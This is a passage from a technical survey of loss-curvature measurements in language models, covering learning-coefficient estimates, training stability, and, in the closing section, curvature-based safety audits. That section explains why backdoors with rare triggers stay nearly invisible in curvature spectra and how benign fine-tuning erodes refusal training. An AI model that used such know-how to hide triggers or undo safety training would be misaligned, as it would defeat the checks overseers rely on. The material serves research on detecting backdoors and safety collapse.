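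Noise accounts for most of the weights' movement. After s updates with step size η, it has moved each weight by about √(ηs). For η = 10⁻⁵ and 160 updates, that is 0.04, or about three times the size of a typical weight. A longer run would not fix this, because the reference localization of γ = 100 allows a standard deviation of 0.1 in any direction where the loss is flat.

In the sweep, the full model's loss rose to 10.56, close to the 10.83 for guessing uniformly among 50,304 tokens. If every checkpoint ends at a similarly high loss, the estimate is little more than a constant minus the original loss. Consistent with this, the full model's estimate had a correlation of −0.99 with its original loss across the 154 checkpoints, although a constant final loss explained the estimates much less well after the first 2,000 training steps.

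The reference settings failed in a different way. At the smaller step size, the gradient term effectively fine-tuned the model on the bracket strings, so the loss fell below its starting value. The estimates were negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, although an LLC cannot be negative.

A chain stays inside the region only if localization is about 7,000 times as strong as the reference value. At that strength, the loss gradient has almost no effect, and the chain samples only the Gaussian around the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues therefore drew from such Gaussians directly, discarded draws outside the region and reweighted the rest by their loss.

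Inside the region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. With perturbations of 2.5% of a typical weight, the average rise in K differed from the Fisher prediction by a median of 0.04%. At τr² = 10,000, the terms beyond curvature made up 0.03% of the estimate. The quadratic formula was sufficient, so the group evaluated it with SLQ for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, using four probes of 32 steps each.

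Between τr² = 10⁴ and 10⁶, q grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in τr² and did not level off. Therefore, q gives no single count of constrained directions, and the exact LLC, the limit as τ goes to infinity, remains unknown.

Independent draws confirmed the SLQ results up to τr² = 10⁴. At τr² = 10⁶, the count depends on eigenvalues near 10⁻⁶. 32 Lanczos steps may resolve these poorly, even though the four probes agreed to within about 1.4%.

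### Which quantities follow causal effect

Ji and colleagues measured a component's causal effect as the KL divergence after setting its output to zero. They correlated changes in this effect between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in three geometric quantities, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives median rank correlations. The last column uses the median effect across the model instead of each component's own effect.

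| Quantity | All components | 26 circuit components | 118 others | Model-wide median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| q at τr² = 10⁶ | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain curvature | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace follows a component's causal effect only slightly better than it follows the model-wide trend. Pairing each trace with the effect of a random other component still gave an association of 0.26. Some of the association is therefore specific to the component, but a rising trace in one head is weak evidence that that head in particular is becoming more important.

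The group also mixed weights from different checkpoints to find out what caused changes in a component's Fisher trace. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, earlier layers for 35%, and the rest of the model, mainly later layers, for 44%. A head's Fisher trace can therefore rise even if the head's own weights stay the same.

The count at τr² = 10⁶ is more specific to each component but barely follows the growth of the circuit. The formula suggests that this is because q changes little when an already large eigenvalue grows. If an eigenvalue grows from 0.001 to 0.1, its contribution to the trace grows a hundredfold, but its contribution to q rises only from 0.4995 to 0.499995. Ji and colleagues conclude that the circuit components grew mainly along directions that the data already constrained.

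Better sampling would not remove this limitation, because even an exact LLC does not measure how important a component is. Suppose a model's output is sθ plus Gaussian noise. Its LLC is ½ for every nonzero s, but the damage from setting θ to zero grows as s².

**Gain curvature** is the second derivative of K when the component's whole output is scaled up or down. It closely follows the causal effect, as expected, since setting an output to zero is scaling it all the way down. Computing it takes only a few forward passes and no Lanczos runs. When Ji and colleagues adjusted for gain curvature, the correlation between the trace and the causal effect fell from 0.51 to 0.07.

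None of the single-component measures handles redundancy well. The eight heads in the first layer are redundant, so removing them all together does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. The sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of the separate effects, but only 0.03 with the joint effect. A measure of how two components' outputs interact did somewhat better, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

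### From synthetic strings to natural text

At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates and causal effects of the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 on synthetic strings. For brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16, and among attention heads it was −0.18. These estimates used τr² = 10, where q is nearly proportional to the Fisher trace (rank correlation of at least 0.997), so the drop applies to the trace as much as to the LLC.

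The natural text contained only 177 scored closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings. This small sample limits how far the result generalizes, but it does not explain why the two measurements disagree, since both used the same 177 positions. The severity of the intervention does not explain the disagreement either, because shrinking each output by only 1% gave a correlation of 0.19.

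Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on natural text, where other components may contribute. Part of the circuit seems to operate there, though, since removing the stack subspace lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%.

The correlation also depended strongly on how the noise was scaled. The main analysis scaled it to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. When the group instead gave every weight noise of the same absolute size, the correlation rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text.

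The exact LLC does not depend on such choices, because rescaling a parameter multiplies the low-loss volume by a constant and leaves the exponent unchanged. Estimates at a finite temperature do depend on them, so the figure of 0.16 does not support a general conclusion about loss geometry. A correlation of 0.86 would be equally unreliable if researchers chose the units after seeing the results.

### Better samplers and stricter calibration

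The developers of these methods already knew that plain SGLD is unreliable. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. These networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, and their exact LLC is known. At the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant share of its runs diverged.

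RMSProp preconditioning, which scales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients, made SGLD accurate over a wider range of step sizes. It also made SGLD better at ranking networks by their LLC. For tracking training, this ranking matters more than the absolute values.

Hitchcock and Hoogland then tried both plain and preconditioned SGLD on attention heads in a four-layer language model, where the true LLC is unknown. Preconditioned SGLD gave consistent curves over training and failed visibly when the step was too large. Plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no sign of a problem.

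No theorem yet explains why either version works. Existing proofs generally require the gradient to grow at most linearly far from the minimum, but the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N.

Researchers also calibrate the settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing τ. A larger τ keeps the draws closer to the trained model and reduces bias, but makes the estimate noisier. If τ is too small, the chain may escape to another basin. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses preconditioned SGLD and, in its language-model experiments, restricts the draws to attention weights.

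*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects a setting if the loss spikes, keeps drifting or stays strongly correlated from step to step, or if independent chains don't level off at the same value. The researchers repeated these checks at every checkpoint.

Ji and colleagues' sweep would not have passed them, because in 90.5% of the single-component cases they examined, the average loss still rose from the first half of the last 60 updates to the second. They also used SGLD without preconditioning, so their displacements do not apply directly to the version the developers recommend.

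A loss trace can level off after the model's predictions have changed completely, so the usual checks do not show that a chain has stayed local. Preconditioning is meant to help the chain explore the same distribution faster, and with γ = 100 that distribution still allows weights to change by several times the size of a typical weight. Recording KL divergence and weight displacement alongside the loss would detect the problem.

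Because the loss inside the region is quadratic, a well-calibrated chain that stayed there would probably just reproduce the quadratic formula. For Pythia-1B, the study therefore undermines the idea that SGLD reveals local structure beyond the Fisher spectrum. It does not refute the mathematics of the LLC, the results on linear networks or the training stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in a much smaller model. The study covers only one language model and one synthetic task.

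Draws that leave the region may still be informative. In Ji and colleagues' sweep, the SGLD estimates tracked how the model's activations gradually came to encode the distance to the most recent unmatched bracket. The adjusted correlation was 0.46, higher than for any local quantity. The correlation for changes between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02, so the estimates followed the slow trend but not its timing.

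In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested LLC estimates on larger Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Higher estimates generally went with less tolerance for compression. When they compressed the models by rounding weights to fewer bits, the relation was close to linear over much of training. This supports the estimates as measures of sensitivity to weight changes. But the Hessian's trace might predict the same result, because small random rounding errors raise the loss roughly in proportion to the trace. Comparing the LLC with the trace would show whether the LLC improves the prediction.

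Retraining is a more direct test of susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet used them to decide which tokens a three-million-parameter model should learn from more or less, and sped up or delayed the formation of its induction circuit.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the same approach to a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers to train other models. The reward model favoured long and heavily formatted answers. The paper used susceptibilities to reweight its training data, to try to lower the loss on questions where style favours the wrong answer and raise it where style favours the right one.

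After retraining, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the first kind of question and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the second. The target and these scores came from the same benchmark, but the weights also reduced the bias in related models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. Susceptibilities can therefore guide changes to training data at this scale, although the experiment neither tested whether the draws stayed local nor identified a circuit behind the bias.

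## Curvature as evidence about training dynamics

Susceptibilities estimate how training would respond to different data. Researchers can use the Hessian to make a simpler prediction, the largest learning rate (the multiplier on each gradient step) at which gradient descent stays stable. They can test this directly by changing the learning rate.

### The stability limit

Near a minimum, let x be the distance from it along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The loss contains the term ½λx², whose slope is λx. A step with learning rate η therefore changes x to

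x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be between 0 and 2/η. For η = 0.1, the upper limit is 20. If λ is 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the model overshoots the minimum every time but still gets closer. If λ is 21, the factor is −1.1, and the distance grows more than a hundredfold in 50 steps. For a negative eigenvalue, the factor is above 1 at every learning rate, so a smaller rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

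In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that neural networks often train right at this limit. When they used the full dataset at every step, the largest eigenvalue, or sharpness, rose to about 2/η in what is called progressive sharpening. It then hovered there, a state called the edge of stability, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods.

On a quadratic loss, training above the limit would diverge. In a real network, the curvature changes as the parameters move, which can stop the divergence. The two-parameter model f = abx is a simple example. Its best fits all have ab = 1.8 and a sharpness of 5(a² + b²), which is lowest, at 18, when a and b are equal. Starting from a = 2 and b = 1, gradient descent with a tiny learning rate keeps a² − b² at 3 and ends at a sharpness of 23.4. That minimum is unstable at η = 0.1. With this learning rate and the same starting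 point, the error in ab grows from 0.2 to about 0.8 in seven steps, but each overshoot brings a and b closer in size, and the model settles at a sharpness of about 19. Both runs learn the same function, so the difference in sharpness is due only to the learning rate.

### Why Adam needs the preconditioned Hessian

Without momentum, Adam's update is θ ← θ − ηP⁻¹g, where g is the gradient and P is the diagonal matrix of running gradient sizes. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* derives the stability limit by treating P as constant and rescaling the parameters to φ = P^(1/2)θ. The gradient with respect to φ is P^(−1/2)g, and multiplying Adam's update by P^(1/2) gives

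φ ← φ − ηP^(−1/2)g.

This is ordinary gradient descent on φ, and the Hessian in these coordinates is the preconditioned Hessian, P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2).

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit with momentum β and weight decay γ as (2/η − γ)(1 + β)/(1 − β). For the common choice β = 0.9, (1 + β)/(1 − β) is 19, so at a learning rate of 0.001 the limit is about 38,000, compared with about 2,000 without momentum.

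### How long a local expansion lasts

Meterez and colleagues tested how well local expansions predict training, using the 168-million-parameter models whose spectra they measured. They took a checkpoint at every tenth of training and trained from it for another tenth on a simplified loss, keeping Adam's state and the learning-rate schedule. One version of the loss linearized the network but kept the cross-entropy. The other also expanded the cross-entropy to second order, giving a quadratic loss whose curvature is the Gauss-Newton matrix G. They then evaluated the resulting weights in the real network.

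The table shows how long the drop in loss stayed within 10% of the drop in the original run, as a percentage of the whole run. Each cell lists the results for batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024, and the maximum possible value is 10.

| Starting checkpoint | Linearized network | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0, 1.0, 2.3 | 0, 0, 1.9 |
| 70% | 4.5, 3.5, 7.7 | 1.0, 1.9, 4.8 |
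| 90% | 10, 10, 10 | 9.0, 8.4, 10 |

In the middle of training, the quadratic version failed sooner than the linearized one, so changes in the curvature of the cross-entropy explain part of the error. Early in training, both versions failed almost immediately, so the network's nonlinearity must have contributed. A curvature estimate from the first tenth of training may be out of date after another 0.3% of the run, or about nine million tokens.

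The expansions' success late in training may be due to small steps as much as to a simpler loss surface. These runs lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, so the parameters moved less towards the end. With a constant learning rate, the expansions tracked training very poorly. Neither version includes the residual term R, so the experiment does not test the effect of negative curvature.

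### Instability from step size and from noise

With small batches, the curvature varies from step to step. Suppose the curvature of a batch of B examples along one direction has mean λ and variance σ²/B. Each step then multiplies the average of x² by (1 − ηλ)² + η²σ²/B, apart from noise in the gradient itself. This factor is below 1 if

η < 2/(λ + σ²/(λB)).

For large batches, the limit is 2/λ, as before. For very small batches, it becomes a limit on the ratio η/B, so halving the batch size is as destabilizing as doubling the learning rate. With λ = 10 and σ = 100, the largest stable learning rate is 0.2 for the full dataset, 0.18 for batches of 1,024, and 0.002 for single examples.

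Meterez and colleagues looked for these two patterns by training on the quadratic loss with Adam's preconditioner held fixed. They multiplied the learning rate and the batch size by factors from ¼ to 4, with ten random seeds for each combination. Each run lasted for a tenth of the token budget or until the loss reached 100. For models trained with batch sizes of 1 and 64, the boundary between stable and unstable settings followed a constant ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is a stochastic edge of stability. For a batch size of 1,024, the boundary was a fixed learning rate, as at the deterministic edge that Cohen and colleagues described.

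Halving the learning rate always made the simulation stable, so the learning rate used in training was at most about twice the stability limit. This result excludes the 1% of sequences with the most extreme preconditioned curvature. With them included, nearly all settings diverged after a single spike. Rare tokens can cause such spikes in the same way that nearly dead neurons inflate curvature, because the first step after the token reappears is enormous. Adam normally updates its preconditioner during training, so the spikes are partly a result of holding it fixed in the simulation.

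The average of x² is also an imperfect test of stability. Meterez and colleagues give an example in which each step multiplies x by 0 or −2 with equal probability. The average of x² doubles at every step, but almost every run soon reaches zero. In some of their experiments, halving both the learning rate and the batch size turned a stable setting into an unstable one, which cannot happen under the average-square theory. So in some cases, typical runs were probably stable even though the average of x² was not.

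### Where the two groups agree

Cai and colleagues examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs. Their workshop abstract mentions models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, while the full paper describes four sizes, from 43 to 787 million.

They first deal with negative curvature, which makes the quadratic approximation diverge at every learning rate even though real training does not. They define the edge of convexity as the state in which the most negative eigenvalue is at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one. The abstract calls this state universal in language-model training, but in a sweep over model sizes, 79 of the 90 checkpoints at the three lowest learning rates met the criterion.

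To isolate the effect of the learning rate, they added a quadratic penalty that raised the lowest estimated eigenvalue to zero. They then simulated 25 to 50 steps at several learning rates to find the lowest rate at which the parameters exploded. At many checkpoints, that rate was close to the one used in training.

Both groups find that large-batch training usually runs near the deterministic edge, and that lowering the learning rate can take training off the edge, after which sharpness rises again. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate fell to 30% of its peak, and at 35 of the 41 later checkpoints none of the tested learning rates caused an explosion. When the learning rate fell only to 70% of a higher peak, training was back at the edge at 26 of 36 checkpoints.

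The groups disagree about small batches. In Cai and colleagues' smallest model, the edge was present through most of training at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024, but at 256 it disappeared after an early phase. Meterez and colleagues suggest that the simulations were too short to detect slow instability. A disturbance that grows by 1% per step is only 1.6 times larger after 50 steps. A tenth of Meterez and colleagues' token budget takes about 4,600 steps at a batch size of 64, and over that many steps the same disturbance would grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁹.

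The objection is fair, but the longer simulation assumes the curvature stays fixed for a tenth of training, and their own expansions fail much sooner at early checkpoints. Whether small-batch training is "at the edge" therefore depends partly on how long the quadratic approximation has to hold. Reporting the growth rate per step would avoid choosing a cutoff.

**Negative curvature.** Meterez and colleagues found large negative eigenvalues in the preconditioned Hessian, but Cai and colleagues usually did not. The negative eigenvalues that Cai and colleagues found were mostly less than a tenth of the size of the largest positive eigenvalue. The choice of text may explain part of the difference, because Cai and colleagues removed sequences with rare tokens before measuring curvature.

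The methods also differ. When Cai and colleagues ran Lanczos on ten separate mini-batches, the top eigenvectors agreed closely across batches, but the bottom ones were nearly perpendicular. They therefore estimated the lowest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by I − s(A + cI), using a new mini-batch each time, where A is the preconditioned Hessian plus weight decay and s is a small step. If the vector diverges, c is too small to cancel the negative curvature, and they try a larger value. Extreme eigenvalues estimated from one sample are biased outward, and changing the batch reduces this bias. Meterez and colleagues used a fixed sample of 10 million tokens, so some of that bias may remain in their estimates. Applying both methods to one checkpoint, with and without the rare tokens, would show which difference matters.

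### Critical sharpness

The measure that Kalra and colleagues introduced in January 2026 needs no Hessian-vector products. The critical learning rate is the smallest one at which the next update would increase the loss, and critical sharpness is 2 divided by this rate. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the update direction Δ from the optimizer, and compute the loss at the current parameters θ.
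2. Compute the loss at θ − ηΔ, starting with the value of η found in the previous measurement.
3. If the loss is lower than at θ, double η until it is higher. If it is higher, halve η until it is lower. The critical rate now lies between two values that differ by a factor of two.
4. Test the midpoint and keep the half that contains the critical rate. Repeat until the ends differ by about 6%, which takes about four tests.
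5. Divide 2 by the final midpoint.

After the first, each measurement takes five or six forward passes. The method also works with fused attention and sharded parameters because it doesn't need second derivatives.

On a quadratic loss, the result is ΔᵀHΔ/Δᵀg. For plain gradient descent, Δ is the gradient, so this ratio is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of the gradient's squared length along its eigenvector. This average equals α₁, the first coefficient of a Lanczos run started from the gradient. In the two-parameter model at a = 2 and b = 1, the average is 25.8, while an exact search along the gradient gives 24.2 because the loss is not quite quadratic.

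Kim and Lee show in *A Simple and Efficient Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* that the limit for this directional curvature stays at 2/η with momentum and adaptive optimizers, since Δ already includes their effects. This limit determines whether the next step lowers the loss, whereas the limit of about 38/η for Adam determines whether oscillations grow over many steps.

An average leaves out most of what a full spectrum contains. A value of 50 could mean that the whole gradient lies along directions with curvature 50, or that half lies along curvature 100 and half along flat directions. Positive and negative curvature can also cancel. If nine tenths of the weight is at curvature 10 and one tenth is at −80, the average is 1. Eigenvectors perpendicular to the gradient do not contribute, however sharp they are. The average is only the first moment of the weighted distribution, whereas the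 1,200-step runs of Meterez and colleagues match 2,399 moments.

The omission matters in practice. When Kalra and colleagues trained a small image classifier on the full dataset, the sharpness rose gradually, but the critical sharpness stayed almost constant at first and then jumped to the limit. The critical sharpness did better on a language model with about 100 million parameters, where it followed the preconditioned sharpness through warm-up, a constant learning rate and decay, although its values were lower.

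Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness on published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. It fell quickly at the start, then rose through the rest of pretraining on four trillion tokens and a further stage on 50 billion. This is good evidence of progressive sharpening at seven billion parameters, but not of the edge of stability, because the measurements used batches about 60 times smaller than those in training, which changes the threshold. The original optimizer states were also unavailable, so the researchers rebuilt them by collecting gradients for 100 steps without updating the model.

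The same search can take its direction from one dataset and measure the loss on another. Kalra and colleagues used this to choose a mixture of general web text and mathematics for further training. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the loss on web text rose after only a small update. A mixture with about 70% web text allowed the largest update that did not raise the loss on any of the tasks. When they trained the model on a billion tokens, about 60% web text gave the best balance between improving at arithmetic word problems and keeping general knowledge. The agreement is encouraging, although it comes from one model and one pair of datasets.

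### Detecting when Adam stalls

Sharpness limits the step size but does not show whether training will make progress in flatter directions. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* proposes several further estimates.

The first is the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the absolute value of the smallest, before and after Adam's rescaling. The matrices [100 0; 0 1] and [50.5 49.5; 49.5 50.5] both have eigenvalues 100 and 1. Rescaling each parameter separately can turn the diagonal matrix into the identity, but it cannot lower the condition number of the other, because that matrix's sharp and flat directions involve both parameters equally.

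The **diagonal mass** measures this difference. It is the sum of the squared diagonal entries divided by the sum of all squared entries, which is 1 for the first matrix and 0.51 for the second. For a large Hessian H, z⊙Hz estimates the diagonal, where z is a random sign vector. With a single probe, this estimate has the same squared length as Hz, so the diagonal mass always appears to be 1. Averaging K probes leaves a bias of (1 − ρ)/K, where ρ is the true diagonal mass, and the paper gives a formula that removes it.

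Lanczos runs also give estimates of the share of eigenvalues that are clearly negative and the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in nearly flat directions. If the gradient share stays large while negative curvature is substantial, Adam may have stalled.

The paper tests these estimates on networks that fit images or shapes and on artificial test functions. The largest model has 91.4 million parameters, and none is a language model.

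| Problem | Reduction in condition number | Diagonal mass | Share of negative eigenvalues | Result with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000-parameter network | 16-fold | 0.04 | 0.92 | reached numerical precision |
| Shape-fitting network (SIREN) | 372-fold | 0.06 | 0.67 | comparable to second-order methods |
| Image-fitting network (FINER) | 887-fold | 0.98 | 0.19 | stalled at a saddle |
| Test function with many saddles | 1.3-fold | 0.02 | 0.46 | stalled at a saddle |

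No column separates the successes from the failures. Adam succeeded on the first problem despite a low diagonal mass and mostly negative eigenvalues, and stalled on the third despite an excellent rescaling. The share of the gradient in flat directions was at most 0.005 at the end of all four runs, so it does not clearly identify a stall either. The estimates help explain a stall when the run is compared with one using another optimizer, but the paper does not establish a threshold that predicts one.

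Another problem with the condition number is that it doesn't describe the flattest directions when a matrix has negative eigenvalues, because the smallest eigenvalue is then the most negative one. For language models, measuring the share of negative eigenvalues would also require many Lanczos steps. The paper counts eigenvalues below −0.1% of the largest, but if the spectrum fills a range symmetric around zero, its 96 steps resolve values near zero only to about 2%.

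### What the measurements can distinguish

How much of the spectrum a researcher needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Measurement needed |
|---|---|
| The next update will lower the loss | critical sharpness |
| Large-batch training is at the deterministic edge | largest preconditioned eigenvalue |
| Small-batch training is at the stochastic edge | simulations that vary learning rate and batch size |
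| Most of the possible improvement lies in flat directions | deep spectra from the gradient and from a random probe |
| Many directions have slightly negative curvature | deep spectrum, checked on separate data |

Stability depends on how the Hessian varies between batches as well as on its average, so even the exact spectrum of the average Hessian would not be enough to settle the third claim.

A change in sharpness during training is weak evidence that the model has learned something new. At the deterministic edge, the largest eigenvalue stays near a limit set by the learning rate, so halving the rate lets it double. OLMo-2's learning rate fell the whole time its critical sharpness rose, so one would expect a rise whatever the model was learning. Negative curvature also changes with the learning rate. In Cai and colleagues' decay experiments, the most negative eigenvalue shrank in magnitude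 from about −850 to between −540 and −56 once the rate was below half its peak.

Weight scale can have a similar effect. Normalization layers make a transformer's output insensitive to the overall size of some weights. Doubling these weights reduces their raw curvature to a quarter. It also halves their gradients, so the preconditioned curvature falls only to half once Adam's running averages have adjusted. Multiplying the raw curvature by the squared length of the weights removes this effect.

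The usual plot of sharpness against training time cannot separate these causes, but experiments can. The learning rate and training batch size affect the raw Hessian only through the path that training took, so the Hessian at a fixed checkpoint does not depend on them. One can therefore continue training from a single checkpoint with different learning rates or batch sizes, on the same data, and see whether the runs develop different curvature. With Adam, the preconditioner can also change while the Hessian stays the same. Combining the Hessian from one checkpoint with the preconditioner from another would show which of them changed. The same controls would strengthen claims based on learning coefficients or on the alignment of kernel eigenvectors during grokking.

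## What a safety claim needs from a curvature estimate

Suppose a developer claims that a language model has no backdoor, meaning no hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, and offers a curvature spectrum as evidence. The spectrum describes one matrix, calculated from one sample of text. The claim follows only if each of these steps holds:

| Step | What has to hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
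| Numerical error | The estimate is close to the true value for that matrix | An error of 10⁻² hides a curvature of 0.001 |
| Choice of matrix | The matrix measures what the claim is about | The gradient covariance nearly vanishes on text the model predicts well |
| Data and loss | The sample contains the behaviour, and the loss responds to it | A rare trigger never occurs in the sample |
| Parameter units | Rescaling the weights does not change the conclusion | A layer looks sharp only because its weights are small |
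| Causal role | Changing the direction changes the behaviour | A kernel eigenvector matches a feature that the model computes in some other way |
| Generalization | The result holds on inputs that nobody measured | In Pythia-1B, an association found on synthetic strings was much weaker on natural text |

A longer or more precise Lanczos run only reduces the numerical error.

### One function, several curvatures

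In the two-parameter model f = abx, doubling a and halving b leaves every output unchanged. But it multiplies the curvature along b by four and divides the curvature along a by four. All the models in this table compute f = 2x:

| a | b | Hessian | Largest eigenvalue | Share of its eigenvector in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ½ | [1.25 11; 11 80] | 81.5 | 98% |
| 2 | 1 | [5 11; 11 20] | 25.8 | 78% |
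| √2 | √2 | [10 11; 11 10] | 21 | 50% |
| ½ | 4 | [80 11; 11 1.25] | 81.5 | 2% |

An auditor would attribute the sharp direction to b in the first model and to a in the last, although the two models behave identically.

Language models allow the same rescaling. In a Llama-style MLP, multiplying the up projection by 3 and dividing the down projection by 3 doesn't change the model's output, but it raises the down projection's curvature ninefold. Raw sharpness is therefore a poor way to compare layers or separately trained models. It is safer for comparing one model before and after a short fine-tuning run, because the weights barely change size.

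Some quantities don't depend on the parameters' units. One is the number of positive and negative eigenvalues, and every Hessian in the table has one of each. Two curvature matrices at the same weights, A from ordinary text and B from harmful requests, can also be compared through the eigenvalues of A⁻¹B if A is invertible. Rescaling the parameters by a diagonal matrix D turns A and B into D⁻¹AD⁻¹ and D⁻¹BD⁻¹, which leaves those eigenvalues unchanged.

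### A behaviour triggered once in a million tokens

In a hypothetical example, a backdoored model misbehaves at one token in a million. At those tokens, the loss has a curvature of 10,000 along a direction in which the loss on all other tokens has none. Averaged over all text, the curvature in that direction is only 0.01, while the largest eigenvalue of the full curvature matrix is 1,000.

If the largest eigenvalue λ₁ is 1,000, resolving an eigenvalue of 0.01 takes about √(1,000/0.01) ≈ 316 Lanczos steps, by the rule of thumb that m steps give a resolution of λ₁/m². If the matrix also has eigenvalues down to −1, the same reasoning gives about 3,000 steps. The sample also has to be large, because triggers occur only about once per million tokens. A sample of 200,000 tokens has an 82% chance of containing none, and ten million tokens contain about 10.

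Even many Lanczos steps on a large sample would probably not reveal the backdoor. If the i-th eigenvalue is 1,000/i, about 20,000 eigenvalues lie within 10% of 0.01. The backdoor adds one more, but a count estimated from a single random probe is typically off by about 200. The gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues are also far too small for Lanczos to isolate the backdoor's eigenvector.

If half the tokens in a targeted sample are triggers, the curvature along the backdoor's direction rises to 5,000, well above the largest ordinary eigenvalue. Lanczos would then find that direction in a few steps, using a few thousand tokens. But an auditor who can collect such a sample has already found the backdoor, so curvature would only help to locate it in the weights.

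The curvature could also be far below the assumed 10,000, because a well-learned backdoor can look nearly flat even on its own trigger. If the model gives the triggered answer with probability q = 0.9999, the factor q(1 − q) in the Fisher matrix is only about 0.0001. The tangent kernel of the token scores does not contain this factor.

### Safety training undone by fine-tuning

Refusal of harmful requests is much easier to study, because researchers can collect as many examples as they need. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to refuse, then fine-tuned them on 100 harmless instruction examples. In one Llama version, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0% to 85.7%. Fine-tuning on just ten safety examples brought that share back to 0%.

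The group attributes the collapse to curvature. For each weight matrix, they computed the largest eigenvalue on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. Safety training had lowered this eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. After the harmless fine-tuning, it rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's down projection. In a control model trained and tested on science questions, it rose 1.2-fold.

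Their matrix is the gradient covariance, so it depends on how probable the model finds the refusals. In the earlier two-token example, if the label is always the refusal and the model gives it probability q, the gradient covariance is (1 − q)². When q falls from 0.99 to 0.967, the gradient covariance rises about elevenfold, while the Fisher value q(1 − q) rises only about threefold. Part of the increase may therefore come from refusals becoming less likely. Part of the earlier flattening may likewise come from the model having learned the refusals, since the 100 requests came from its safety-training data. Changes in refusal probability can't explain the whole pattern, because less likely refusals would increase the gradients in every layer, but the middle layers became flatter. Drawing the labels from the model would separate the two effects.

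Guo and colleagues also tested causality by copying the last layer's output at the start of the answer from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But only a normalization step and the unembedding separate that output from the token scores, so copying it is nearly the same as copying the scores, and would restore close to 100% wherever in the network the damage had occurred. A better test would copy back only the weights that had sharpened, and compare the effect with that of copying back a middle layer's weights.

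Choosing harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In the Llama version described above, 54.2% of harmful requests still succeeded, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on random examples. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of why avoiding a conflict at the start is not enough. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H its Hessian. After a short training time t, the parameters have moved by about

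−tg + (t²/2)Hg.

Suppose g has no component in the directions where the safety behaviour is sharply curved, but Hg does. Movement in those directions then grows as t², where t is the training time. The damage is quadratic in that movement, so it grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the early damage by 16.

The paper calls this degradation "structurally inevitable", but the proof assumes that Hg has such a component. Springer and colleagues did not measure it because they considered the second-order calculation too computationally demanding. However, computing Hg takes only one Hessian-vector product, not the full Hessian. If F is the safety Fisher matrix, (Hg)ᵀF(Hg) is then the squared strength of the coupling, apart from a small contribution from flat directions. Their largest model had three billion parameters, so this would be a small calculation.

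Their experiments test a simpler score, ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the change in the weights after fine-tuning. For two small models fully fine-tuned on seven datasets, the score was generally higher for datasets that made the model more harmful. However, it missed a set of 100 instruction examples that raised a harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. It also did not track harm under LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

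Computing the score requires the fine-tuned weights, and a developer who has those can test the model directly. The low rank of F is also weak evidence for the theory, because 100 responses can't produce more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues per weight matrix.

### Detecting backdoors from shared gradients

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) look for backdoors without knowing the trigger. They need a small set of trusted examples on which the model works normally. Using SGLD, they draw random parameter settings near the trained ones and record how the loss on each example changes. They label a new input with the model's own answer, and flag the input if its loss does not rise and fall with the losses on the trusted examples.

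Like the loss kernel, this comparison gives flat directions the most weight. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to lie mostly in these directions, because using sharp ones would damage ordinary performance and reveal the backdoor. If so, a search limited to the leading eigenvectors, which are the sharpest directions, would miss most of it.

| Test | Their method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
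| Image classifiers, 5% of training data poisoned | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Image classifiers, 0.1% poisoned | 0.63 | 0.59 |
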